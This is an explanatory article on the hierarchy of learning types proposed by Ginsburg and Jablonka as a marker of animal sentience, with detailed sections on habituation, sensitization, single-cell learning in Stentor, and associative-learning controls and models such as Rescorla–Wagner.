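# The hierarchy of learning types, from habituation to unlimited associative learning

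## What counts as learning, and the three levels in outline

The hierarchy of learning types sorts what animals can learn into three levels, from the simplest to the most open-ended. Simona Ginsburg, a neurobiologist retired from the Open University of Israel, and Eva Jablonka, an evolutionary theorist at Tel Aviv University, developed it over some two decades and set it out at length in their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*. In non-associative learning, the lowest level, an animal's response to a stimulus changes because it has met that stimulus, or a violent one, before, without linking one thing to another. A snail that stops pulling in its horns after a dozen harmless taps has learned in this way. In limited associative learning, the second level, the animal learns that one event, or one of its own movements, predicts another event, but only when the events are simple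 and the movements belong to its fixed repertoire. Unlimited associative learning, the highest level, is open-ended. The animal can learn about new and complicated things and build on what it has already learned.

Ginsburg and Jablonka hold that any animal capable of the top level of learning is sentient, meaning that it has felt experience of some kind. They make no such claim for the two levels below. Their claim is appealing partly because researchers can test what a bee or an octopus learns but cannot ask it what it feels.

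### A definition that fits cells, animals and machines

Barron and colleagues collected 58 definitions of learning and drew one general definition from them, which *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* quotes: learning is the processing of information from experience to update the properties of a system. This amounts to three conditions, none of which refers to nerves or brains: an experience changes the internal state of the system, the change outlasts the experience, and the changed state alters how the system responds later.

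Ginsburg and Jablonka (2009), in *Epigenetic learning in non-neural organisms*, gave a stricter version for simple learning. First, an input sets off a reaction in the organism. Then the input ends and the reaction stops, but some physical trace of it stays behind, so that the organism is no longer quite what it was. Finally the input returns, and because of the trace the response comes more readily, or after less prompting. (In habituation, where a response fades with repetition, the trace works the other way. Ginsburg and Jablonka count that as learning too, so the last step is best read as a changed response, up or down.)

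Learning differs from mere persistence because it leaves a trace that stays inactive until a cue calls it up. In each cell of a female mammal, one of the two X chromosomes shuts down early in development and stays shut down through later cell divisions. Biologists reasonably call this cell memory, since the original signal is long gone. But the cell has not learned anything, because its altered activity just continues, with no inactive trace to call up. A vaccinated child's immune system, by contrast, is quiet for years and then reacts fast when the virus arrives. Ginsburg and Jablonka's definition of learning covers the immune system, and robots as well.

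Slime moulds are a good test of whether the definition applies to very simple organisms. *Physarum polycephalum* spends much of its life as one giant cell with many nuclei and no nervous system. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reviews an experiment in which Boisseau and colleagues placed a bridge of jelly laced with quinine, a bitter repellent, between the slime mould and its food. The mould showed clear aversion to the bridge at first, but the aversion weakened over five days of repeated exposure. This seems to meet all three conditions for learning: an experience, a lasting change and a different response.

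A machine can also meet the criteria for learning. MuZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Each round of practice changed numbers stored in the program, the changes lasted after practice stopped, and the program then chose different moves.

Many lasting changes fall outside the definition, including growth. A calf runs better at a month old than on its first day partly because its legs are longer and stronger, and they would have grown whatever the calf had experienced. Injury is a harder case, because it does come from an event and can last for life. A dog that limps after being hit by a car does so because its leg is damaged. Its body holds no record of a relation between a stimulus and a response that a later stimulus could call up. If the same accident also makes the dog cower at the sound of an engine, the cowering is learned.

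Fatigue is the change most easily mistaken for learning, because a tired animal also responds less and less. The slime mould experiment included a check for this. Moulds that had grown used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. A tired mould, or one whose senses had dulled in general, would have ignored both.

Some researchers define learning differently. *What is learning?* (2013) defines it as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment, without reference to inner states. Jan De Houwer and Sean Hughes later extended that approach to genes, machines and groups, and De Houwer has remarked, in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, that evolution itself could count as a species learning. Sharov (2022), in *Consciousness and Learning from the Biosemiotic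 Perspective*, prefers a narrower definition. He would call habituation and its opposite, sensitization, "plasticity", and keep the word learning for cases where an animal memorizes a specific new pattern of signals or behaviour, or an association that depends on context. That disagreement is largely about terminology, but there is also a factual dispute. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* treats it as an open question whether single-celled organisms learn at all. Ginsburg and Jablonka count habituation and sensitization as learning and accept that single cells can learn, and their lowest level depends on this broad view.

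### Stimulus, response and the two kinds of conditioning

The upper two levels both concern associations, which psychologists describe using terms that go back to Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. A stimulus is anything an animal can detect, such as a sound, a smell or a touch. A response is the animal's reaction to it, which can be salivating or a change in heartbeat as well as running away.

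An unconditioned stimulus, or US, matters to an animal without any training. Food makes a hungry dog salivate, and an electric shock makes it jump. A conditioned stimulus, or CS, comes to matter because it predicts a US. Reinforcement is the effect by which an outcome drives learning, and such an outcome is called a reinforcer. Ginsburg and Jablonka count punishing outcomes as reinforcers, as well as rewarding ones.

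In classical conditioning the animal learns that one stimulus predicts another. A dog hears the drawer that holds the tin opener, and shortly afterwards gets its dinner. After enough evenings it drools at the sound of the drawer. The sound is the conditioned stimulus (CS) and the food is the unconditioned stimulus (US). Dinner arrives whether or not the dog drools.

In operant conditioning, often called instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. A dog gets a biscuit when it sits, so it sits more often. The biscuit is the reinforcer, and the dog has learned a link between its own action and a result.

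Real cases mix classical and operant conditioning. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, point out that an animal trained to press a lever for food learns that pressing brings food, but also that the lever, as an object in the world, predicts food. Conversely, an animal that learns that a certain smell signals prey also learns to adjust its bite to that prey. Bronfman and colleagues therefore prefer the terms "world learning" and "self-learning", though they admit that this division is also an idealization. "Classical" and "operant" remain the usual terms for describing experiments, because they refer to what the experimenter arranged.

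### Sentience, and what the scale is for

Ginsburg and Jablonka use "sentience" and "consciousness" as synonyms. In *Consciousness*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) describe it as a mode of being with subjective, private experience, in which an animal perceives the world and its own body, as in seeing red, smelling jasmine or sensing a touch, and has feelings such as pain, pleasure or hunger. The animal has these experiences from a point of view and feels them to be its own.

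A sentient animal need not have language, remember its past as past, plan ahead or think about its own mind. Bronfman and colleagues use colour to distinguish minimal consciousness from a higher form that evolved later. Seeing red and experiencing its redness is minimal consciousness, while being aware of the thought that one is seeing red belongs to the higher form.

Detecting something, reacting to it and learning about it are not enough for sentience. In *Living and Experiencing*, a reply to fourteen commentaries on an earlier article, Jablonka and Ginsburg say that single-celled ciliates and amoebae learn by habituation or sensitization. They add that learning is much older than sentience, and they reject the view that every living thing feels. In *The origin of consciousness*, a popular article, they grant that the AI system MuZero has a superhuman ability to learn but judge it to be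 as conscious as a washing machine.

If some learners feel and others do not, sentient animals must have first appeared at some point, and the scale is a tool for dating their appearance. Fossils do not preserve feelings, but biologists can find out which living animals have a given kind of learning and use the relationships among those animals to estimate when it arose. This method needs a transition marker, an ability whose presence shows that the step to sentience is already complete. Unlimited associative learning is the candidate.

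Sentience arose no later than a marker of this sort did, and it may be older. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) collect evidence that the top level probably exists in most vertebrates, in some arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. These lineages are so distantly related that they suspect three separate origins. The vertebrate one would date to no later than the Cambrian, the period beginning around 540 million years ago in which most major animal groups first appear as fossils.

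The three levels are part of a longer sequence. *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition* (Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2021) lists five transitions: from learners without neurons to the first learners with them, then to limited associative learning, then to unlimited associative learning, then to animals that can imagine and plan, and finally to human thought with symbols. The dating problem concerns the third transition, to unlimited associative learning.

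### The levels side by side

| Level | What the animal learns | Typical animal | Claim about sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-associative learning | To respond less to a repeated stimulus (habituation), or more strongly in general after a strong or harmful one (sensitization) | Hydra, a tiny freshwater polyp | Does not mark it |
| Limited associative learning | That a simple stimulus, or a stereotyped action, predicts an outcome | *Aplysia*, a sea slug | Does not mark it |
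| Unlimited associative learning | That a new, compound stimulus or a new sequence of actions predicts an outcome, even across a gap in time; the lesson can support further learning and is quick to revise | Honey bee, octopus, rat | Marks it, in living organisms |

In the last column, "does not mark it" leaves open whether an animal is sentient. Birch and colleagues call the top level a positive marker, so an animal that has it counts as sentient, while an animal that lacks it may or may not be. They conjecture that sea slugs, segmented worms and roundworms lack it, but add that researchers have studied too few species to be sure.

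According to Bronfman and colleagues, learning is limited in different ways in the sea slug *Aplysia* and the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. *Aplysia* can only strengthen or weaken links between stimuli that already trigger its reflexes. *C. elegans* learns about each feature of a combined stimulus separately, and no experiment has shown it learning about the combination as a whole.

The hydra is the least secure entry. In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues knew of only one report of conditioning in cnidarians, the group that includes hydras, jellyfish and sea anemones, and nobody had replicated it. Experimenters have since reported conditioning in a sea anemone and a box jellyfish, so the bottom row should not be taken to represent all cnidarians.

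### A honey bee on each level

An animal on a higher level keeps the abilities of the lower ones. The honey bee is a convenient example because much of the testing can use one small movement. When an experimenter fixes a hungry bee in a tube with its head free and touches one of its antennae with sugar water, the bee sticks out its tongue. This reflex needs no training.

If the experimenter repeatedly touches the bee's antenna with weak sugar water but never lets it drink, the bee sticks out its tongue less reliably and eventually stops. This decline is called habituation. A single taste of strong sugar water has roughly the opposite effect, called sensitization. For a short time, the bee is readier to stick out its tongue at other things, such as a puff of scent, that it would otherwise have ignored. In neither case has the bee learned that one thing predicts another.

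For the second level, the experimenter blows a scent over the bee and gives it sugar water a moment later. After a few pairings, the bee sticks out its tongue at the scent alone. The response is the same reflex as before, but the bee has learned a simple association through classical conditioning, with the scent as the CS and the sugar water as the US.

The top level requires abilities beyond learning a new trigger. One is second-order conditioning, in which an animal uses one learned signal to learn another. Once a bee reliably sticks out its tongue at one scent, an experimenter can present a second scent followed by the first, without sugar, and the bee may then respond to the second scent too. Birch and colleagues cite experiments in which honey bees do this with smells, and others in which bees learn to associate new visual patterns, made up of several features, with an outcome. They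 also cite signs that bees can link a scent to an outcome that follows after a gap, but they treat these cautiously because it is hard to be certain that the smell has gone by the time the outcome arrives.

These results come from separate experiments, some with smells and some with sights. When Birch and colleagues wrote, they knew of no experiment that tested the abilities together in honey bees, for example through second-order conditioning across a time gap with a compound stimulus. They knew of none in rats, rabbits, pigeons or goldfish either. They therefore call it a credible conjecture that honey bees have all the abilities, and they acknowledge that bees may learn sights and smells by two distinct mechanisms, each of which falls short of the top level.

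## Habituation and sensitization

A honey bee that stops sticking out its tongue at weak sugar water may have habituated, or its tongue muscles may be tired. Habituation by definition excludes weaker responses caused by tired muscles (motor fatigue) or dulled sense organs (sensory adaptation), so experimenters need ways to distinguish it from both. Sensitization, the opposite change, can strengthen responses to stimuli unrelated to the harm that caused it.

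### The hallmarks of habituation

In 1966 the neuroscientists Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer reviewed the experiments on habituation and listed nine features that recur across species. The list gave researchers a working test for whether a fading response counts. Specialists met in 2007 to revise it, and Rankin and colleagues (2009), in *Habituation revisited*, changed little but added a tenth feature, about long-term habituation. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, use the example of a cat that turns its head when a bell rings, and the features are easiest to follow with that cat in mind:

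1. The response weakens as the bell repeats, steeply at first and then more slowly.
2. It returns if the bell stays silent for a while (spontaneous recovery).
3. After several rounds of ringing and rest, it weakens faster than it did in the first round (potentiation).
4. Faster ringing weakens it faster or further.
5. The response to a quiet bell weakens faster than the response to a loud one, which may not weaken at all.
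6. Ringing that continues after the cat has stopped responding delays the recovery.
7. The cat also responds less to similar sounds (generalization).
8. A different stimulus, usually a strong one, brings the response to the bell back (dishabituation).
9. That other stimulus loses its restoring effect if it repeats.
10. Some habituation lasts for days or weeks.

*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* gives the current wording of the fourth feature, which adds that more frequent stimulation speeds up later recovery.

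Spontaneous recovery shows that the cat is uninjured, but it doesn't rule out fatigue, because tired muscles also recover with rest. The speed of recovery helps distinguish fatigue from habituation. A muscle should need a longer rest after working at a fast pace than at a slow one, whereas a habituated response tends to return sooner after rapid stimulation.

Habituation is also specific to the stimulus, though it generalizes to similar stimuli. If the cat ignores the bell but turns at a very different sound, its neck muscles still work. Its ears might still have adapted to the pitch of the bell, but dishabituation can rule that out. If the cat turns to the bell again after a mouse runs past, neither tired muscles nor adapted ears can explain why it had stopped, because seeing a mouse would fix neither. Davis and Egger describe a more direct check, in which researchers record electrical activity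 at the first relay in the brain's hearing pathway. The bell still produces as much activity there as before, although the cat no longer moves.

How fast a response fades is a poor guide to how much an animal has learned. Davis and Egger illustrate this with startle experiments from around 1970. Weak sounds made the startle fade quickly, consistent with the fifth feature, but when all the animals were later tested with the same sound, those that had heard strong sounds had changed more. Similarly, rats that heard sounds close together stopped startling sooner, but rats trained with long gaps showed the larger drop in a later test at a common spacing. The short gaps themselves caused part of the fast decline, because an animal startles less at any sound that closely follows another.

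### A memory that leaks

A simple model reproduces several of these features. Suppose an animal's memory of recent taps is a single number, x. Each tap adds 0.25 to x, and only a fraction d of the new total remains when the next tap comes. The response to a tap is 1 − x, where x is the value just before the tap. This model is called a leaky integrator because it adds up its input while the total gradually decays.

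If each tap adds 0.25 to an animal's memory x, and a fraction d of that memory remains by the next tap, the strength of each response is 1 − x. An animal that has felt no taps has x = 0 and responds at full strength, which is 1. When d is 0.8, x is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 just before the second tap, so the response is 0.8. Before the third, x is (0.2 + 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.36, and the response is 0.64. Each response is 0.8 times the one before, so the responses approach zero. With slower tapping, more of the memory fades between taps, so d is lower. When d is 0.5, the responses settle at 0.75, because once x reaches 0.25, as much memory fades between taps as each tap adds.

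| Tap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response, fast tapping (d = 0.8) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Response, slow tapping (d = 0.5) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

In this model the response fades, recovers with rest and fades further under faster tapping, but the speed of recovery is wrong. Suppose the fast taps come once a minute. The same leak then gives d = 0.5 for taps about three minutes apart. After a long run of taps, x is close to 1 in the fast-tapped animal and 0.25 in the slow-tapped one. The memory drains at the same pace in both animals, so the one with more of it takes longer to recover. Counting from the moment the next tap would have come, the fast-tapped animal needs about 13 minutes to get back to 95% of its full response, and the slow-tapped animal about 7. A tired muscle would recover in this way, but real animals tend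 to recover sooner after fast taps.

The psychologist John Staddon proposed putting two leaky memories in a row. The taps go into a fast-draining memory, and the response it still allows becomes the input to a slow-draining one. The table shows why this helps. Twenty fast taps pass on 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, about 4.9 in total, because the fast memory soon blocks nearly everything. Twenty slow taps pass on about 15.5. If the slow memory leaks little during the session, slow tapping fills it roughly three times as full, and it then takes a long time to empty. After rapid tapping, most of the lost response is due to the fast memory, which empties quickly. Staddon and Higa (1996), in *Multiple time scales in simple habituation*, fitted a chain of this kind to extensive habituation data from a nematode worm. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) reaches the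 same conclusion with a more general model, in which a single unit's recovery rate does not depend on how often the stimulus came, and adding a second unit in series corrects this.

### Habituation in a single cell

Habituation does not require nerve cells. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism, is a single cell large enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors itself to a surface and filters food from the water, and when jolted, it contracts into a ball within milliseconds. It cannot feed while contracted, so contracting at harmless jolts wastes feeding time. If a jolt of the same strength repeats, *Stentor* stops contracting in response.

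Rajan, Makushok and colleagues (2023), in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, confirmed several hallmarks of habituation in *Stentor*. Weaker taps led to faster habituation, and a strong tap still made a habituated cell contract, which is evidence against exhaustion. In a population, the share of cells that contract falls smoothly. When the researchers followed cells individually, however, 20 of the 22 cells in one analysis showed a significant single drop, from contracting at most taps to contracting at few. The population curve was smooth because different cells dropped at different times. The single drop fitted the data better than a gradual decline within each cell, but the analysis could not strictly exclude a gradual decline.

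*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. *eLife* published it as a reviewed preprint, which means the reviews appear beside a paper that has not yet been revised. A small electromagnetic piston tapped dishes of cells from below. Each cell received 60 taps, rested, and received 60 more. The taps came 1, 2 or 3 minutes apart and the rest lasted 1, 2, 3 or 5 hours, giving 12 conditions. With 100 cells in each condition and 120 taps per cell, the experiment yielded 144,000 records of whether a cell contracted.

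The number of taps mattered more to habituation than their spacing. The typical cell took 11 taps to fall to half its starting response when the taps came every minute, 12 when they came every two minutes and 13 when they came every three, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Spacing clearly affected recovery. After an hour's rest, cells had regained 70% of their original response if the taps had been one minute apart, 47% if two minutes and 33% if three. This quicker recovery after rapid tapping matches the hallmark, and a single leaky memory cannot produce it. However, sixty taps take three times as long at three-minute intervals as at one-minute intervals, so the slow-tapped cells also had the longest training, and the design cannot fully separate the effects of spacing and training time.

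### Learning faster the second time

Potentiation is hard to establish because a cell that has only partly recovered will also seem to learn faster. In the leaky integrator with d = 0.8, suppose the rest ends while x is still 0.36. The response is then 0.64 on the first tap of the second series and 0.51 on the second, a level the first series reached only on its fourth tap. The response reached 0.51 sooner because it started lower, even though the animal learned no faster.

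Ramdas and colleagues therefore distinguish weak from strong potentiation. In the weak form, responses in the second series are lower than those to the same-numbered taps in the first, from the second tap on. In the strong form, the response also falls at a different speed from the same level. The leaky integrator cannot produce the strong form, because whenever its response is 0.64, its memory is 0.36 and its next response is 0.51, in either series. If a real cell's response falls faster from 0.64 in the second series, something besides the ordinary memory must have changed and stayed changed through the rest period. Ramdas and colleagues call this a second-order memory, a slower store that the ordinary memory fills and that changes how quickly the ordinary memory works next time.

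The strong form was tested by plotting how fast the response declined against its level, with one curve for each series of taps. Leftover habituation alone would make the two curves overlap, with the second starting lower. The curves differed in all 12 conditions, and the difference shrank as the rest between series grew longer. With taps a minute apart and an hour's rest, cells needed about 36% fewer taps to halve their response in the second series, even though they began it at a lower level. How well a cell had recovered did not predict how much faster it learned, which suggests that leftover habituation and faster learning depend on memories that fade separately.

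These findings depend on a model, because each cell's probability of contracting at a given tap, and the speed at which it habituates, are estimated from a smooth curve fitted to its 60 yes-or-no responses. The argument also assumes that each level of response corresponds to one level of memory. If a cell instead responded at full strength until its memory crossed a threshold, and then almost stopped responding, its responses would not reveal a partial memory. A cell that looked fully recovered might then begin its second series halfway to the threshold and learn faster without any second-order memory. Ramdas and colleagues acknowledge that a step-like response would invalidate the argument, and the responses of cells tapped once a minute did drop abruptly. However, the responses of cells tapped every two or three minutes declined more gradually, and their curves shifted as well.

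The reviewer who most doubted potentiation had seen the effect in earlier *Stentor* work, suspected it was only incomplete recovery, and at first read the new data the same way. Ramdas and colleagues' plots of speed against response level convinced the reviewer otherwise. The reviewer still asked about one odd curve, from cells with taps two minutes apart and an hour's rest, which the team traced to a slight difference in the shape of the fitted curve. A second reviewer found the conclusions about potentiation hard to follow. The team says it will make its claims about how potentiation decays more tentative in the revised version. It also proposes testing potentiation directly by interrupting a series of taps, restoring the cell's response to its starting level by some other means, and checking whether the cell still habituates faster when the taps resume.

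### What changes inside *Stentor*

In animals, lasting memories usually depend on making new proteins, and drugs that block protein production tend to impair these memories. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Albright and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Stentor* cells given two such drugs, cycloheximide and puromycin, instead habituated faster and stayed habituated longer.

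The result makes sense if new protein helps the cell forget. In the model Rajan and colleagues favour, repeated taps inactivate the touch receptors on the cell's surface, and the cell needs new protein to recover. A cell that cannot make protein would then lose responsiveness more quickly, because it would recover less between taps, and would regain responsiveness slowly afterwards.

Their other experiments indicate that the inactivation depends on calcium and on enzymes that add phosphate groups to proteins or remove them. Extra calcium in the water improved learning, and drugs that inhibit those enzymes impaired it. One of the drugs, KN-93, slowed habituation and made it shallower. KN-93 acts on CaMKII, an enzyme that nerve cells use to strengthen their connections, but it also blocks some calcium channels, so this experiment alone cannot show which effect was responsible. Reducing the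 amount of one calcium-binding protein by interfering with its gene's messages sped up habituation, according to the fuller abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*. That protein seems to hold habituation back in normal cells.

When a habituated *Stentor* divides, both daughter cells can stay habituated. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes experiments in which learned responses passed from one slime mould (*Physarum*) to another when the two cells fused. Wallace Marshall, who led the *Stentor* work, suggests in UCSF's account of it that nerve cells may have inherited their learning machinery from older, free-living cells that could already learn. The shared use of calcium and CaMKII is compatible with this idea, but cells use calcium signals for so many purposes that two lineages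 could have independently come to use them for learning.

If the change in *Stentor* is in the touch receptors, it may look like sensory adaptation, which the definition of habituation excludes. In a cat, one can separate the ear from the pathway behind it, but in *Stentor* the sense organ and the memory are in the same membrane. The evidence against simple adaptation is that stimulating one region of the cell's surface habituates the whole cell, according to work cited by Rajan and colleagues (2023). If the stimulated receptors had only become fatigued, the rest of the surface would be as responsive as before.

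### Sensitization and its mechanism

Researchers understand sensitization best in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill and its siphon, a fleshy spout, when something touches the siphon. If the touch repeats, the response habituates and the withdrawal shrinks. *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* summarizes evidence that part of the cause lies at the endings of the touch-sensitive nerve cells, where less calcium enters and fewer packets of transmitter are ready for release. The next cell therefore receives a weaker signal.

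An electric shock to the slug's tail strengthens the same withdrawal. Eric Kandel and his colleagues traced the mechanism from the 1970s on. The shock excites a separate group of nerve cells, which release serotonin onto the endings of the touch cells. The serotonin raises the level of a messenger molecule, cyclic AMP, inside those endings. Cyclic AMP activates an enzyme that closes certain potassium channels by adding phosphate groups to them. Potassium flowing out of the cell normally helps to end each nerve impulse, so with these channels closed the impulse lasts longer. More calcium then enters, the ending releases more transmitter, and the slug withdraws harder at the next touch. The effect of one shock lasts minutes or longer. Repeated shocks can produce an effect that lasts days or weeks, and unlike *Stentor*'s habituation, this longer form needs new proteins.

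Sensitization doesn't require the touch and the shock to come together. Serotonin reaches the touch cells whether or not anything has just touched the siphon, so the slug reacts more strongly to touch without having learned that a touch predicts a shock. According to EBSCO's *Habituation and sensitization*, a habituated sensory neuron releases less transmitter, whereas sensitization needs other neurons to act on the sensory neuron.

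Habituation and sensitization can occur at the same time in one animal. In 1970 Philip Groves and Thompson proposed that a new or intense stimulus sets off both, and that the visible response is the net result. Their dual-process theory explains why a very loud bell may produce no visible habituation, since sensitization can hide it. It also offers another explanation of dishabituation, in which the mouse leaves the cat's habituation to the bell intact and adds a burst of sensitization. The cat's renewed response would still rule out tiredness, because a tired neck could not turn.

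Experiments on startle support the idea that habituation and sensitization act at different places in a reflex. Davis and Egger report that in rats a loud background noise strengthened startle-like movements evoked by electrical stimulation at various points along the startle pathway. The movements weakened with repetition when the experimenters stimulated an early part of the pathway, but not when they stimulated the part that leads directly to the spinal cord. A similar split occurs in the human eyeblink. When a mild electric pulse to a nerve in the face is repeated, the component of the blink about 10 milliseconds after the pulse grows, while a later component, at 25 to 40 milliseconds, shrinks. Habituation thus seems to act nearer the sensory end of a reflex and sensitization nearer the motor end.

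Long-term habituation and sensitization fit less neatly into non-associative learning. Rats startled by very loud sounds come to fear the place where they heard them, and this fear makes them startle more on later days. *Context-Specific Habituation*, a review by Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), shows that habituation can also be tied to the place where it happened. Some learning classed as non-associative may therefore involve associations.

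### Why this level does not count as evidence of sentience

Habituation occurs in organisms that few people think have feelings. Besides slime moulds and *Stentor*, Rajan and colleagues list reports of it in bacteria and plants. *Spirostomum*, another single-celled organism, can habituate without a nucleus. *Minimal motifs for habituating systems* (Smart and colleagues, 2024) cites ample evidence that individual nerve cells habituate in a laboratory dish. Thompson and Spencer did much of their own work on leg reflexes in cats whose spinal cord they had cut off from the brain, and those reflexes both habituated and sensitized. If habituation were a sign of sentience, these results would be evidence that a spinal cord cut off from the brain is sentient.

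Ginsburg and Jablonka accept that single cells learn but deny that every living thing feels, so they cannot treat this level of learning as a mark of sentience. Someone who thinks all life feels will not share their reason, but would call *Stentor* sentient because it is alive, so its habituation would add no evidence. Neuroscience News credits *Stentor* with "biological cognition" because it compares present information with past experience and changes its behaviour accordingly, but the leaky integrator does the same with one stored number.

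*Stentor* may also be capable of associative learning, which ranks above habituation and sensitization. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reports an experiment in which the cells seemed to link one event with another.

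## What separates associative from non-associative learning

Associative learning depends on how two events relate to each other. Suppose one group of rats hears twenty tones, each followed by a mild shock, and another group gets twenty tones and twenty shocks at unrelated times. If only the first group comes to freeze at the tone, the arrangement of the events must have made the difference, since both groups had the same number of tones and shocks. Habituation and sensitization need no such arrangement, because a repeated tone alone can produce habituation and a strong shock alone can produce sensitization.

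The same reasoning applies when an animal learns about its own actions. One rat gets food when it presses a lever. A second rat, called a yoked control, gets food whenever the first does, regardless of its own behaviour. If food simply makes rats more active, both will press their levers more often, but if rats learn that pressing brings food, only the first will.

Associative and non-associative learning are simple to define but hard to tell apart in practice, because an animal in a conditioning experiment is exposed to repeated stimuli and strong stimuli as well as the pairings.

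### Contiguity and contingency

Contiguity means closeness in time, while contingency means that one event changes the chance of another. The dog that drools at the sound of the drawer has also heard the fridge humming just before every dinner, but the fridge hums all day. The hum and dinner are contiguous, but the dog can't use the hum to predict when dinner is coming.

Psychologists often measure contingency as ΔP, the chance of the US when the CS is present minus the chance of the US when it is absent. If a rat gets a shock in 40% of the periods with a tone and in 10% of the periods without one, ΔP is 0.3. If shocks are as frequent without the tone as with it, ΔP is zero, however many times tone and shock have coincided.

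Animals are sensitive to how well one stimulus predicts another (contingency), not just to how often the two occur together. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rescorla showed that adding shocks between the tones weakens a rat's fear of the tone, even when the number of tone-shock pairings stays the same. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, by the cognitive neuroscientist Samuel Gershman and colleagues, relies on this finding and notes that no conditioning occurs when the unconditioned stimulus is as common in the background as it is with the conditioned stimulus. The paper concludes that even Pavlovian conditioning is more sophisticated than the textbook picture of two stimuli becoming linked. It leaves open whether a single cell could match that sophistication, so a cell that responds to pairings has not necessarily learned about contingency.

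### Sensitization that looks like conditioning

Sugar sensitizes honey bees, so a bee that gets a scent and then sugar several times may respond to the scent only because it has recently had sugar. This is pseudo-conditioning, a response to the CS (here, the scent) that looks like associative learning but comes from the US (the sugar) alone. Experimenters detect it by changing the arrangement of the scent and sugar while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

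| Training | What the animal gets | If the US only sensitizes it | If it has linked CS and US |
|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | The same shocks or food, with no CS | Responds to the CS at test about as much as paired animals do | Responds less than paired animals |
| Unpaired | As many of each event, kept well apart | Responds about as much | Responds less |
| Random | As many of each event, at unrelated times | Responds about as much | Responds less |
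| Differential | One CS with the US, another CS without it | Responds to both stimuli | Responds mainly to the CS that came with the US |

An old claim about *Stentor* rests on an experiment that lacked such a control. The experimenter gave cells light and electric shock together, and the cells later contracted in response to the light. According to *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, the study had no group that got shocks alone. The shocks may have made the cells more likely to contract in response to any stimulus.

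*Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations* describes an experiment on fruit-fly larvae that used an unpaired control. In paired training, about 20 larvae spent two and a half minutes on a dish containing bitter quinine, with an odour in the air, and then the same time on a plain dish with no odour. They went through this cycle three times. In unpaired training, larvae met the odour on the plain dish instead. At the test, the odour came from one side only, and after three minutes the experimenters counted the larvae on each side. The score is the number on the odour side minus the number on the other side, divided by the total. For example, 5 larvae on the odour side, 13 on the other and 2 in the middle would give a score of −0.4. The unpaired group's score shows how much of the paired group's avoidance would have appeared without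 the pairing.

Unpaired training is an imperfect control because animals learn from it too. If quinine never comes with the odour, the odour predicts a period without quinine, and the larvae may come to like it. Part of the difference between paired and unpaired animals then comes from the unpaired ones learning that the odour is safe. Rescorla proposed random training for this reason. Under a truly random schedule, the CS predicts neither the US nor its absence, though a few chance pairings early on can still produce some learning.

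Differential training gives each animal both stimuli, so experimenters don't have to compare separate groups. But an animal may respond more to one stimulus because it is louder or more familiar, so experimenters usually swap the roles of the two stimuli for half the animals.

Non-associative changes may also contribute to associative learning. Çevik (2014), in *Habituation, sensitization, and Pavlovian conditioning*, points out that the unconditioned stimulus (US), such as food or a shock, usually touches the body, while the conditioned stimulus (CS) comes from further away. She argues that animals tend to habituate to distant stimuli, and that an association forms when sensitization from the US prevents habituation to the CS. If she is right, the two kinds of learning share mechanisms. Experiments can still distinguish them, because the sensitization has to act on the CS, and whether it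 does depends on how the two stimuli are arranged.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule and blocking

Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in 1972 that explains why contiguity is not enough. On each trial, the strength V of a stimulus changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here α stands for how noticeable the CS is and β for how fast the US drives learning. Both lie between 0 and 1. λ is the maximum associative strength the US can support, which is zero on a trial without the US. ΣV is the total associative strength of all the stimuli present on the trial. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected.

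Suppose a light, A, comes before food, with αβ = 0.2 and λ = 1. On the first trial the animal does not expect food, so the error is 1 and A gains 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8, so A gains 0.16 and reaches 0.36. The gains shrink until A predicts the food almost fully.

Now add a sound, B, so that A and B come together before the food. If A has already reached 1, then ΣV is 1, the error is zero, and B gains nothing on any trial. If neither stimulus has any history, the error on the first AB trial is 1 and each gains 0.2. Together they now predict 0.4, so on the next trial the error is 0.6 and each gains 0.12. They share the prediction and end near 0.5 each. Partial training with A gives results in between:

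| Trials with A alone | Strength of A before AB training | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Until learning is complete | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The equal split depends on A and B being equally noticeable. If A were three times as noticeable as B, A would end at 0.75 and B at 0.25.

The failure to learn about B is called blocking, and Leon Kamin demonstrated it in rats in the late 1960s. Rats that had already learned to fear a noise learned little about a light then added to it, while rats without that earlier training learned to fear the light. Both groups had seen the light come before the shock equally often, so neither a mechanism that counted pairings nor sensitization by the shocks that followed the light could explain the difference.

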